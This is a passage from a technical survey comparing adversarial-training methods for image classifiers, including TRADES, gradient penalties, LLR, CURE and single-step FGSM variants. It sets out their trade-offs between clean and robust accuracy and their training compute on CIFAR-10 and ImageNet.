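| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β increases, robust accuracy rises less for each point of clean accuracy lost. The gain per point lost is more than six points between β = 0.1 and 0.2, two points between 1 and 2, and less than half a point between 3 and 5.

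Robust accuracy under AutoAttack levels off in the same way. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the small WideResNet-28-4 with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 3 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 47.51% to 49.53%, but raising it further to 9 added only 0.35 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

The measured trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. ExGrad mixes weight updates computed on clean and attacked images, and a radius R limits how far the mixture may depart from equal shares. Increasing R from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered clean accuracy from 83.75% to 79.77% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.51% to 59.23%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.25% to 49.96%.

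PGD can also overestimate the robustness of models trained with TRADES when β is small. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) looked for training runs in which accuracy was far higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack, a symptom of gradient masking. With β = 1, this happened in one of six runs on CIFAR-10 and in all ten on CIFAR-100, but it never happened with β = 6. The low-β end of a curve measured only with PGD may therefore be too high.

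### Comparing methods at equal clean accuracy

The remedy is to train each method at several settings and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy. If no two networks have the same clean accuracy, one can interpolate between neighbouring points.

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) makes such a comparison on CIFAR-10. Its variant of adversarial training reached 88.08% clean accuracy and 51.46% under PGD-20, compared with 87.91% and 41.50% for a TRADES network. The clean accuracies are too close for the choice of β to explain the ten-point lead under PGD-20. But the TRADES figures come from the β = 0.4 network in the table above, which used another group's training recipe.

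In the CIFAR-10 tests of Qin and colleagues, LLR had two points more robust accuracy than the retrained ReLU version of TRADES, at almost the same clean accuracy. It led the retrained softplus version by 2.3 points, but that network had 1.8 points more clean accuracy. In the ResNet-18 sweep, raising β from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy by that much and raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, which would more than cover LLR's lead. The sweep used a smaller network and a weaker attack, however, so the ranking at equal clean accuracy remains open.

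### Raising the penalty weight on Swin-B

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the weight of the gradient penalty on Swin-B, the ImageNet transformer on which it came within five points of adversarial training. They multiplied the classification loss by 2 − λ and the penalty by λ. Moving λ from 1.2 to 1.4 thus raises the ratio of the two weights from 1.5 to 2.3. To save compute, they fine-tuned the λ = 1.2 network for 30 epochs at each new weight. The results in percent:

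| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1.2 | 77.78 | 51.58 |
| Penalty, λ = 1.4 | 76.20 | 52.48 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20 | 56.12 |

The larger weight raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The 30 extra epochs may account for part of the gain. The gap in robust accuracy to the adversarially trained baseline narrowed to 3.6 points, but the penalized network's clean accuracy was a point lower than the baseline's. Interpolating between the two penalized networks gives about 51.9% robust accuracy at the baseline's clean accuracy of 77.20%, a gap of 4.2 points. Robust accuracy peaked at λ = 1.4, so no weight in the sweep matched adversarial training.

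A conventionally trained Swin-B has 84.19% clean accuracy. The penalty at λ = 1.2 lowers this by 6.4 points, and adversarial training lowers it by 7.0. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones still have substantially lower clean accuracy. It lists a robust Swin-L with 78.80% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while an ordinary Swin-L reaches about 86%.

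*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* suggests why small gradients and high clean accuracy conflict. In its experiments, training after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness. The last few points of accuracy required considerably larger gradients, which a gradient penalty discourages.

### The gap at each perturbation size

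Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the λ = 1.2 network and the adversarially trained one at smaller perturbation sizes. The accuracies are in percent and the gap is in points:

| Test ε | Penalty | Adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.78 | 77.20 | −0.58 |
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 72.46 | 0.42 |
| 2/255 | 66.20 | 67.38 | 1.18 |
| 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 | 4.54 |

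The gap at 1/255 is too small to rank the methods, because it is within the standard error of such an accuracy even when measured on 10,000 images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that they trained the baseline only at ε = 4/255, and that adversarial training at a smaller ε might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255. They also scaled the penalty for 4/255, so neither network was tuned for the weaker attacks.

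The evaluation at larger perturbations, up to ε = 32/255, used PGD-100, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The gap grew further but always stayed below ten points. Below 12/255, accuracy remained about a hundred times higher than chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. Near 32/255, a small gap means little because both networks' accuracy approaches zero.

The Taylor argument predicts that the gap grows with the perturbation size ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, to first order, training on equal shares of clean and attacked images is the same as adding (ε/2)‖g‖ to the clean loss, where g is the input gradient and the attack determines which norm is used. The gradient penalty and this form of adversarial training therefore differ only in the higher-order terms, which the penalty leaves out. These terms are negligible for very small ε, but the leading one grows with ε².

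Doubling ε from 1/255 to 2/255 multiplied the gap by 2.8, and doubling it again multiplied it by 3.8, close to the factor of four expected from a quadratic error. The agreement is only rough, since accuracy does not follow the loss exactly. The factors are 1.8 and 2.9 if the gap is measured from the penalized network's 0.58-point lead on clean images.

Measurements of the loss are more direct evidence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network has the higher loss very close to the clean image, but the penalized network's loss is higher farther along the attack direction, as described earlier. The accuracies in the table cross in the same way. Fine-tuning for ten epochs with the penalty computed at images with added Gaussian noise, instead of at the clean images, raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04% without reducing clean accuracy.

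*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* also reports a gap that grows with perturbation size on MNIST. Its regularizer penalizes the network's response along a few directions computed from the pattern of active ReLU units. The regularized network and one trained with PGD-40 both reached about 99.5% clean accuracy. The paper limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to a fraction of the image's length. Under AutoAttack, the two networks were within 0.1 points of each other at a fraction of 0.02, but adversarial training led by 0.6 points at 0.05, 5.2 at 0.1 and 15.7 at 0.15. The paper attributes the regularizer's decline to larger perturbations leaving the region where its first-order expansion describes the network.

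### LLR at 16/255

Qin and colleagues tested LLR on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, four times the usual size. They compared their ResNet-152 with two published networks, under their Untargeted attack and under an attack towards one random wrong class. In percent:

| Training | Search steps in training | Clean | Untargeted | Random-target attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
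| The same with denoising layers | 30 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| LLR | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

Here LLR and plain adversarial training are tied on robust accuracy, since an accuracy near 6% has a standard error of about 0.75 points on the 1,000 test images used. LLR's clean accuracy is 12.9 points lower, far more than chance could produce. At 4/255, LLR was ahead on both measures. Its clean accuracy there was 72.7%, and training for the larger ε lowered it by more than 21 points.

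The training schedule raises a doubt about this result. According to the paper, ε rose from zero to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training stopped after 55. If neither number is a misprint, LLR never trained at an ε above about 10/255.

Qin and colleagues also question whether robustness at 16/255 is a sensible goal. The attacks added faint parts of other objects to the images and, in one picture of a bobsled, erased the curb beside the track. The threat model assumes that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, which is no longer obviously true for changes this visible.

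### Gradient regularization, LLR, adversarial training and TRADES side by side

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks with all four methods themselves and measured how smooth the networks were. Their gradient regularization is Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty. On CIFAR-10, they used a WideResNet-40-10 with ε = 0.031. On Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 with 64 × 64 images and ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255).

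Their measure of smoothness is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the outputs per unit of change in the input:

max_{‖x′−x‖∞≤ε} ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

They estimated the maximum with a ten-step gradient search and averaged it over the test images. A lower value means a smoother network. The table gives accuracies in percent under a Multi-Targeted attack with 20 iterations per wrong class.

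| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Robust | Lipschitz | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Robust | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 426 | 93.47 | 4.21 | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74 | 19.15 | 29 | 88.51 | 60.61 | 887 |
| LLR | 91.44 | 14.58 | 95 | 93.44 | 50.21 | 4,796 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51 | 42.11 | 26 | 90.33 | 81.91 | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 42.22 | 28 | 92.27 | 79.46 | 2,145 |
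| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 44.53 | 22 | 90.75 | 82.00 | 397 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 46.05 | 13 | 88.92 | 81.90 | 201 |

Their main experiments used PGD-10, which gave the robustly trained networks at most 2.6 points more, except for LLR on CIFAR-10, which scored 22.05%.

On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularization has clean accuracy within half a point of TRADES with β = 6, but its robust accuracy is 21 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it has lower clean and robust accuracy than both adversarial training and TRADES.

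LLR is harder to judge because it kept much more clean accuracy than the other robust methods. On CIFAR-10, it is 26.5 points behind TRADES with β = 6 under PGD-10. Zhang and colleagues' β = 0.1 network is a closer match, with 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% under PGD-20, 4.5 points above LLR. The architectures and attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that LLR's penalty weight was too small to match the other methods' robustness. Yang and colleagues wrote their own version of LLR, ran each experiment once and did not try to get the best performance from any method. Qin and colleagues' LLR network had far higher robust accuracy, so this table is weak evidence against LLR.

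Smoother networks are generally more robust, but robustness also depends on the margin between the correct class and the others, as in the Jacobian bound. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularization and TRADES with β = 1 produce networks with almost the same Lipschitz constant, yet the TRADES network has more than twice the robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy under PGD-10 on the training images but 43.5% on the test images, so it overfitted severely. Gradient regularization failed to make the network robust even on the training images, where it reached only about 25% under attack.

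### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual ε. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists:

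1. For each class i, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and answer with the class that has the smallest value.
2. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2.
3. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1.

This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from a limited training set. Yang and colleagues trained a network that reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, but only by including those images in the training data.

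They therefore tried to reduce overfitting with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. With TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack from 46.05% to 49.72% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With PGD adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points. They did not combine dropout with gradient regularization or LLR. Both methods were much less robust on the training images, so they had less to gain from better generalization to the test images.

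## How much robust accuracy does each method give for its compute?

On ImageNet, the input-gradient penalty takes about five-eighths of the compute of three-step adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is 4.5 points lower. Earlier papers reported larger savings because they compared against baselines that used 7 or 30 attack steps, probably more than they needed. Adversarial training with a single attack step takes less compute than the penalty. It also has higher robust accuracy than most of the penalties on CIFAR-10, but it has not matched the best penalty on ImageNet. Attacks below use ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet unless stated otherwise.

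### Counting network passes

A network pass is one forward or one backward run through the network. Ordinary training takes two passes per batch, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to update the weights. Each PGD step adds two more, because the attack needs the loss at the current perturbed image and the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. PGD-k adversarial training therefore takes

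2k + 2 = 2(k + 1)

passes per batch. The input-gradient penalty needs a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels, and a weight update that differentiates through both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes in total, which puts the weight update at three.

| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training | Relative to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
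| PGD-1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| PGD-2 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| PGD-3 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| PGD-7 | 16 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| PGD-10 | 22 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| PGD-30 | 62 | 31.0 | 12.4 |

The penalty takes a quarter more compute than single-step training and only a sixth less than PGD-2. It takes 38% less than PGD-3 and 92% less than PGD-30, so the advertised saving depends mostly on the number of steps in the baseline.

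### Measured times on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also timed the three methods in their ImageNet comparison on the same eight V100 GPUs. Averaged over three runs, a batch took 0.749 seconds with ordinary training, 1.848 with the penalty and 2.943 with PGD-3. The penalty therefore took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and PGD-3 took 3.9 times as long, almost exactly the ratios expected from the pass counts.

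If these timings used the recipe's batch size of 512, training for 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would take about 5.3 days with the penalty and 8.5 days with PGD-3. Both methods started from a pretrained network, which shortened a full run from roughly three weeks to one week. These figures exclude pretraining time.

Architecture, data, number of epochs and attack all match here, so the methods can be compared on robust accuracy per unit of compute. The penalty gives 10.3 points of AutoAttack accuracy per pass and PGD-3 gives 7.0. These averages don't show how quickly the gains shrink. The penalty's three passes beyond ordinary training raise robust accuracy from zero to 51.58%, and PGD-3's three further passes add only 4.54 points. Those points may still be worth the extra compute, since no penalty weight in the same study reached PGD-3's accuracy.

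The comparison lacks a single-step baseline that stays robust. The FGSM run on Swin-B, the transformer in this comparison, used a fifth less compute per batch than the penalty but collapsed during training, even though each attack started from a random point. Newer single-step methods prevent this collapse with almost the same compute, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test them on this network.

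### Training time on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman trained the same ResNeXt-34 network with several methods on one consumer GPU and recorded how many hours each took. Their baselines included free adversarial training, from Shafahi and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Free training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, then updates the network and the perturbation. It repeats this m times on each batch and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training.

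In the table, robust accuracy is the share of 1,000 test images that the model classified correctly under all four of Finlay and Oberman's attacks. Accuracies are in percent, and λ is the penalty weight.

| Training | Hours | Clean | Robust | Robust points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.06 | 95.64 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| Free, m = 2 | 1.91 | 93.18 | 36.05 | 18.9 |
| Free, m = 8 | 2.04 | 80.06 | 38.52 | 18.9 |
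| Penalty, finite differences, λ = 0.1 | 5.22 | 93.55 | 29.59 | 5.7 |
| Penalty, finite differences, λ = 1 | 5.15 | 90.98 | 41.31 | 8.0 |
| Penalty, double backpropagation, λ = 1 | 9.89 | 87.38 | 19.63 | 2.0 |
| PGD-7, trained at ε = 2/255 | 10.82 | 93.83 | 46.10 | 4.3 |
| PGD-7, trained at ε = 8/255 | 12.10 | 83.67 | 53.98 | 4.5 |

Three networks have clean accuracy between 93% and 94%, which makes them easy to compare. Free training with m = 2 has 6.5 points higher robust accuracy than the weaker finite-difference penalty and takes little more than a third of the time. PGD-7 at the smaller training ε gains another 10 points over free training but takes almost six times as long.

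The stronger finite-difference penalty looks better, with higher clean and robust accuracy than free training with m = 8, though it takes two and a half times as long. PGD-7 trained at 2/255 is more accurate than the penalty on both measures but takes about twice as long. Finlay and Oberman describe their penalty as about five points less robust than adversarial training, for less than half the training time. At ε = 8/255, the robust accuracy gap is about that size for the network trained at 2/255 but 12.7 points for the one trained at 8/255, which has much lower clean accuracy.

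Counting passes overestimates the training time of PGD-7, which took 5.9 times as long as ordinary training rather than the predicted eight times. A typical layer needs one large matrix multiplication to compute its output, a second for the gradient with respect to its input, and a third for the gradient with respect to its weights. Ordinary training needs all three, but an attack step can skip the weight gradient. PGD-k therefore takes (2k + 3)/3 times as much compute as ordinary training, which is 5.7 times for seven steps.

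By the same reasoning, the double-backpropagation penalty needs six multiplications per layer and should take twice as long as ordinary training. It took 4.8 times as long here, but only 2.5 times on the Swin Transformer. Software may have computed second derivatives less efficiently for this convolutional network. Finite differences avoid second derivatives. They took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, about half the time of double backpropagation, and doubled the penalty's robust accuracy. If both methods used only the multiplications they need, the double-backpropagation penalty would take a third less compute than PGD-3, a slightly smaller saving than the pass count suggests.

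Double backpropagation also uses more memory than PGD, because it has to keep each layer's activations and the intermediate results of the first backward pass until the weight update is finished. PGD can discard them after every attack step. Neither Finlay and Oberman nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report how much memory this takes. The penalized Swin-B trained with batches of 532 images and its adversarial baseline with 512, so the extra memory does not seem to have required a smaller batch.

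On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the finite-difference penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs. Ordinary training took 20.3 hours on the same machine, so the penalty added 61% to 67% to the training time, depending on its weight. This is less than expected from the number of passes, perhaps because some of the time went into loading and preparing images. They compare the 33 hours with earlier adversarial training on ImageNet, which used dozens or hundreds of GPUs for more than a week. The difference shows why penalties looked attractive in 2019, but the networks and hardware also differed. Finlay and Oberman did not train an adversarial baseline themselves, so the comparison doesn't measure robust accuracy per hour.

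### LLR and the 30-step baseline

LLR, which penalizes the error of a linear prediction of the loss, has the largest measured speed-up. Qin and colleagues trained their ImageNet network with it for 110 epochs in 7 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 processors, or 896 core-hours. Their adversarial training baseline took 36 hours, or 4,608 core-hours, for the same number of epochs on the same hardware. LLR also had higher robust accuracy under their attack, so it gave about six times as many percentage points of robust accuracy per core-hour.

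The pass count explains most of the speed-up. LLR needs the gradient at the clean image and later differentiates through it, which takes five passes as in the gradient penalty. Each search step takes two passes, and training at the perturbed image takes two more. With k search steps, the total is

5 + 2k + 2 = 2k + 7

or 11 passes for the two steps used on ImageNet. The baseline took 30 steps and therefore 62 passes. The ratio is 5.6, close to the measured 5.1.

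Whether the baseline needed 30 steps is doubtful. In the same paper, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and tested it with their strongest attack:

| PGD steps in training | Passes per batch | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 84.42 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 83.67 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 10 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | 18 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 34 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

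Increasing the number of steps from 4 to 16 more than triples the number of passes and adds 0.23 points of robust accuracy, which is within the sampling error for 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy falls by 0.9 points.

A four-step baseline on ImageNet would have needed 10 passes, one fewer than LLR. Scaling the 36 hours by the number of passes gives about six hours, so LLR's fivefold speed-up would have disappeared. Qin and colleagues argue that ImageNet often requires many steps because training against short attacks causes gradient masking, but they did not report testing this on ImageNet with fewer steps. The later Swin-B network reached 56% under AutoAttack after training with three attack steps, so 30 are not always necessary, although that result depends on a newer recipe and architecture.

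LLR works better than adversarial training when the search is short. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-8 trained with two-step LLR, using only the linearity term of the penalty, reached 44.50% robust and 90.46% clean accuracy. The same network reached 0% and 76.63% with two-step adversarial training. But the shorter search saves no compute overall, because LLR also needs a fixed number of passes outside the search. Two-step LLR takes 11 passes in total, and four-step adversarial training takes 10. Their robust accuracies are also similar, at 44.50% for LLR and 45.91% for adversarial training, though LLR had higher clean accuracy and adversarial training used a slightly wider network.

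The LLR networks with the best CIFAR-10 scores used 10 or 15 search steps, which take 27 or 37 passes per batch, compared with 16 for PGD-7.

### CURE's short fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their curvature penalty, CURE, as an efficient alternative to adversarial training because it needs two backward passes to compute and 20 epochs of fine-tuning. They estimate that adversarial training with a strong adversary needs around ten backward passes and training from scratch. They did not publish measured times.

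The two backward passes compute only the value of the penalty. Updating the weights requires differentiating through the gradients at two points. Counting five passes for each point gives about ten per batch, the same as PGD-4. CURE therefore uses little compute mainly because it trains for few epochs, and it needs a starting network that has already been trained.

Adversarial training can also start from an ordinarily trained network. In their analysis of curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned such a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, a different iterative attack from PGD. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. For the ResNet-18 trained with CURE, they plot accuracy under PGD-20 as a curve over ε but do not state the value at 4/255, so the exact difference between the two fine-tuning methods is uncertain. The experiment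 does show that the penalty is not the only method that can work with a short schedule.

### Single-step adversarial training

The 0% scores for one and two PGD steps result from catastrophic overfitting, which several small changes can prevent without adding attack steps.

The Fast method, from Wong and colleagues' *Fast is better than free*, starts the attack at a random point in the allowed region and then takes one large step along the sign of the gradient. N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), adds stronger noise and does not clip the result back into the region. Both methods need four passes per batch. The PreActResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained with the Fast method has higher AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the two that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained, one with the input-gradient penalty and one with PGD-3. Those two trained for 300 epochs,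 with five passes per batch for the penalty and eight for PGD-3. At an equal number of epochs, the Fast method would use less compute than either.

Free training loses little robust accuracy in its published form. RobustBench lists its WideResNet-34-10 at 41.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network with the same architecture. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) reaches 44.83% with that architecture. It saves compute by repeating the attack's updates through the first layer alone, with occasional passes through the full network. Finlay and Oberman found a much larger gap of 15 points between free training and PGD-7, so how much accuracy free training loses seems to depend heavily on the settings.

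Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, change the shape of the single step. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, even where the gradient is almost zero. Their l^p-FGSM instead uses

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1)

where g is the input gradient and q lies between 1 and 2. With q = 1 this is FGSM, and with q = 2 each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. The method chooses q separately for each image according to how concentrated the gradient is, which it measures by

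(‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

This quantity is roughly the number of pixels that contribute substantially to the gradient. For two pixels with gradients 3 and 4 it is 1.96, and for gradients 10 and 0.1 it is 1.02. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments it dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. When the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, their method raises q, which moves the pixels with small gradients less. The method needs no extra network passes, and training takes 1.02 times as much compute as with FGSM.

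They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with four single-step methods, using three random seeds each. CURE's larger network has the same architecture. LLR's WideResNet-40-8 needs similar compute per pass, because a wide ResNet's compute is roughly proportional to (depth − 4) × width². We can therefore compare training compute approximately by multiplying passes per batch by epochs. Accuracies are in percent.

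| Training | Passes × epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Robust points per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 × 30 = 120 | 84.89 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Fast | 4 × 30 = 120 | 80.14 | 35.77 | 29.8 |
| N-FGSM | 4 × 30 = 120 | 74.73 | 41.65 | 34.7 |
| l^p-FGSM | 4 × 30 = 120 | 79.81 | 42.43 | 35.4 |
| CURE | 10 × 20 = 200, plus pretraining | 83.11 | 38.50 | below 19.3 |
| LLR | 37 × 110 = 4,070 | 86.28 | 52.84 | 1.3 |

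l^p-FGSM has 3.9 points more robust accuracy than CURE for less compute, but 3.3 points less clean accuracy. Its lead over N-FGSM in robust accuracy is only 0.8 points, not much more than the variation between seeds, though its clean accuracy is five points higher. LLR is far ahead on both measures and costs about 34 times as much.

LLR does poorly in the last column mostly because each increase in compute adds less robust accuracy than the one before. Training l^p-FGSM for 34 times as long would not bring it to 52.84%, since its robust accuracy declined slightly over 200 epochs through ordinary overfitting. The training recipes also differ, and LLR might keep most of its accuracy with fewer epochs or search steps. The table is a fair guide to the compute used to train the published networks, but not to the least compute each method could use.

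Single-step training can also fail, a risk that the pass count doesn't reflect. The Fast networks in Mehouachi and Jabari's AutoAttack test kept 35.77% accuracy, but another set trained with the same method, architecture and ε scored 0.00% under the weaker PGD-50. At ε = 12/255, the Fast method also failed under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM kept 30.17% and l^p-FGSM 32.13%. Anyone using the Fast method therefore has to use a multi-step attack to monitor training and may have to repeat some runs.

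Newer single-step methods come much closer to LLR. Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) trains many of them with the same architecture and protocol. In this benchmark, l^p-FGSM with added noise and a term that encourages consistent predictions reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods. This is about three points below LLR, although the networks and schedules differ.

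### Single-step training on ImageNet

Mehouachi and Jabari also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs. l^p-FGSM reached 28.35% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, compared with 26.28% for N-FGSM and 25.12% for the Fast method. Clean accuracy was between 47% and 51%.

The input-gradient penalty did better on this architecture when the activation function was smooth. With SiLU, it reached 30.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 61.84% clean accuracy. Training took 50 epochs at five passes each, or 250 units, compared with 60 for the single-step methods. PGD-3 used 400 units and reached 33.40% robust accuracy.

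The real gap between l^p-FGSM and the penalty is probably wider than two points, because PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, l^p-FGSM scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. However, the single-step networks used less than a quarter of the compute and a different training recipe. Training a smooth ResNet-50 with l^p-FGSM or N-FGSM for 50 epochs would take 200 units and show whether the penalty's extra pass is worth the compute.

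### Spending compute on larger networks and more data

Network size and training data also affect how much robust accuracy a given amount of compute produces. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) fits scaling laws for adversarial training, which predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The paper uses them to find the best combination for a given amount of compute. It concludes that earlier record-holding models used more compute than their robustness required, and predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much compute is added.

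On RobustBench, its WideResNet-82-8, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. An earlier WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million, has 70.69%. The newer network needs about 30% as much arithmetic per pass as the earlier one, by the depth and width rule above.

Moving up to the paper's largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, multiplies the arithmetic per pass by about 4.6 but raises robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, to 73.71%. Shrinking the largest network would therefore save far more compute than replacing PGD-3 with a gradient penalty, and accuracy would fall by less than the 4.5 points lost with the penalty on ImageNet. However, the two losses come from different datasets, and a penalty might reduce accuracy by more or less on a network this strong.

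On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained models under AutoAttack, and found 56.16% for Swin-B and 59.56% for the larger Swin-L. Swin-L is 3.4 points more accurate but needs a little more than twice the arithmetic per pass. Switching from the gradient penalty to PGD-3 on Swin-B adds 4.5 points for 1.6 times the compute. Someone who has trained a Swin-B with the penalty and has more compute available would therefore do better to switch to PGD-3 before choosing a larger network.

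## Does adding a penalty to adversarial training help?

A penalty can be used to keep fast adversarial training, with one or two attack steps, from collapsing, or to raise the accuracy of full multi-step training. Local linearity penalties usually prevent the collapse, but on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the training images works about as well and takes a third as long. There is much less evidence on multi-step training, and there is reason to expect a linearity penalty to add little. Attacks below use ε = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

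### How single-step training collapses

If the loss is linear across the whole allowed region, training on FGSM examples is the same as training on worst-case examples. Catastrophic overfitting happens when the loss stops being linear across that region.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs. Until around epoch 23, PGD never found a loss more than 5% above the one FGSM found. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the network had learned to resist only the perturbations that FGSM produces.

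A one-pixel example shows how this is possible. Suppose that moving the pixel by uε raises the loss by sin(πu). The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to u = 1, where the loss is unchanged. At u = ½, the loss is higher by 1. FGSM never generates that point, so training does not directly reduce the loss there.

To measure linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point of the allowed region:

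gradient alignment = E( cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) )

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Alignment in the ResNet-18 fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. In the one-pixel example, the gradient keeps its direction for half of the allowed values of u and reverses for the other half, so the average cosine is 0.

The same measurements suggest why the Fast method, which starts FGSM from a random point, is more stable. With a step of size α, the mean squared length of its perturbation over d pixel values is

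d · ( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the perturbation is about 0.89ε per pixel, or 7/255. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness. Averaged over five seeds, with early stopping, the network had 45.35% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 45.60% for the Fast method and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. Neither the Fast method nor FGSM with the shorter step is a general solution. Without early stopping, the Fast method's robust accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 10/255.

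Loss of linearity accompanies the collapse but may not be its whole cause. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that, in experiments on a simple network, high local linearity appeared to be enough to prevent the collapse but was not necessary.

### LLR with one or two search steps

LLR is the clearest case of a penalty making up for a short search. With two steps, it kept 44.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while two-step adversarial training scored 0%. On test images, the two-step LLR network had linear prediction errors similar to those of a network that Qin and colleagues had adversarially trained with 20 steps. The penalty still needs some search, since LLR scored only 1.60% with one step.

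Two-step adversarial training doesn't always collapse, though. In *ZeroGrad* (2021), Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with PGD-2 and measured 48.43% accuracy under PGD-50, 1.6 points lower than with PGD-10 training. Qin and colleagues used a stronger attack, but their two-step network also scored 0% under an untargeted attack. The difference in accuracy must come largely from the training setup, so LLR's 44.5-point advantage is not a general measure of what the penalty adds.

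### GradAlign

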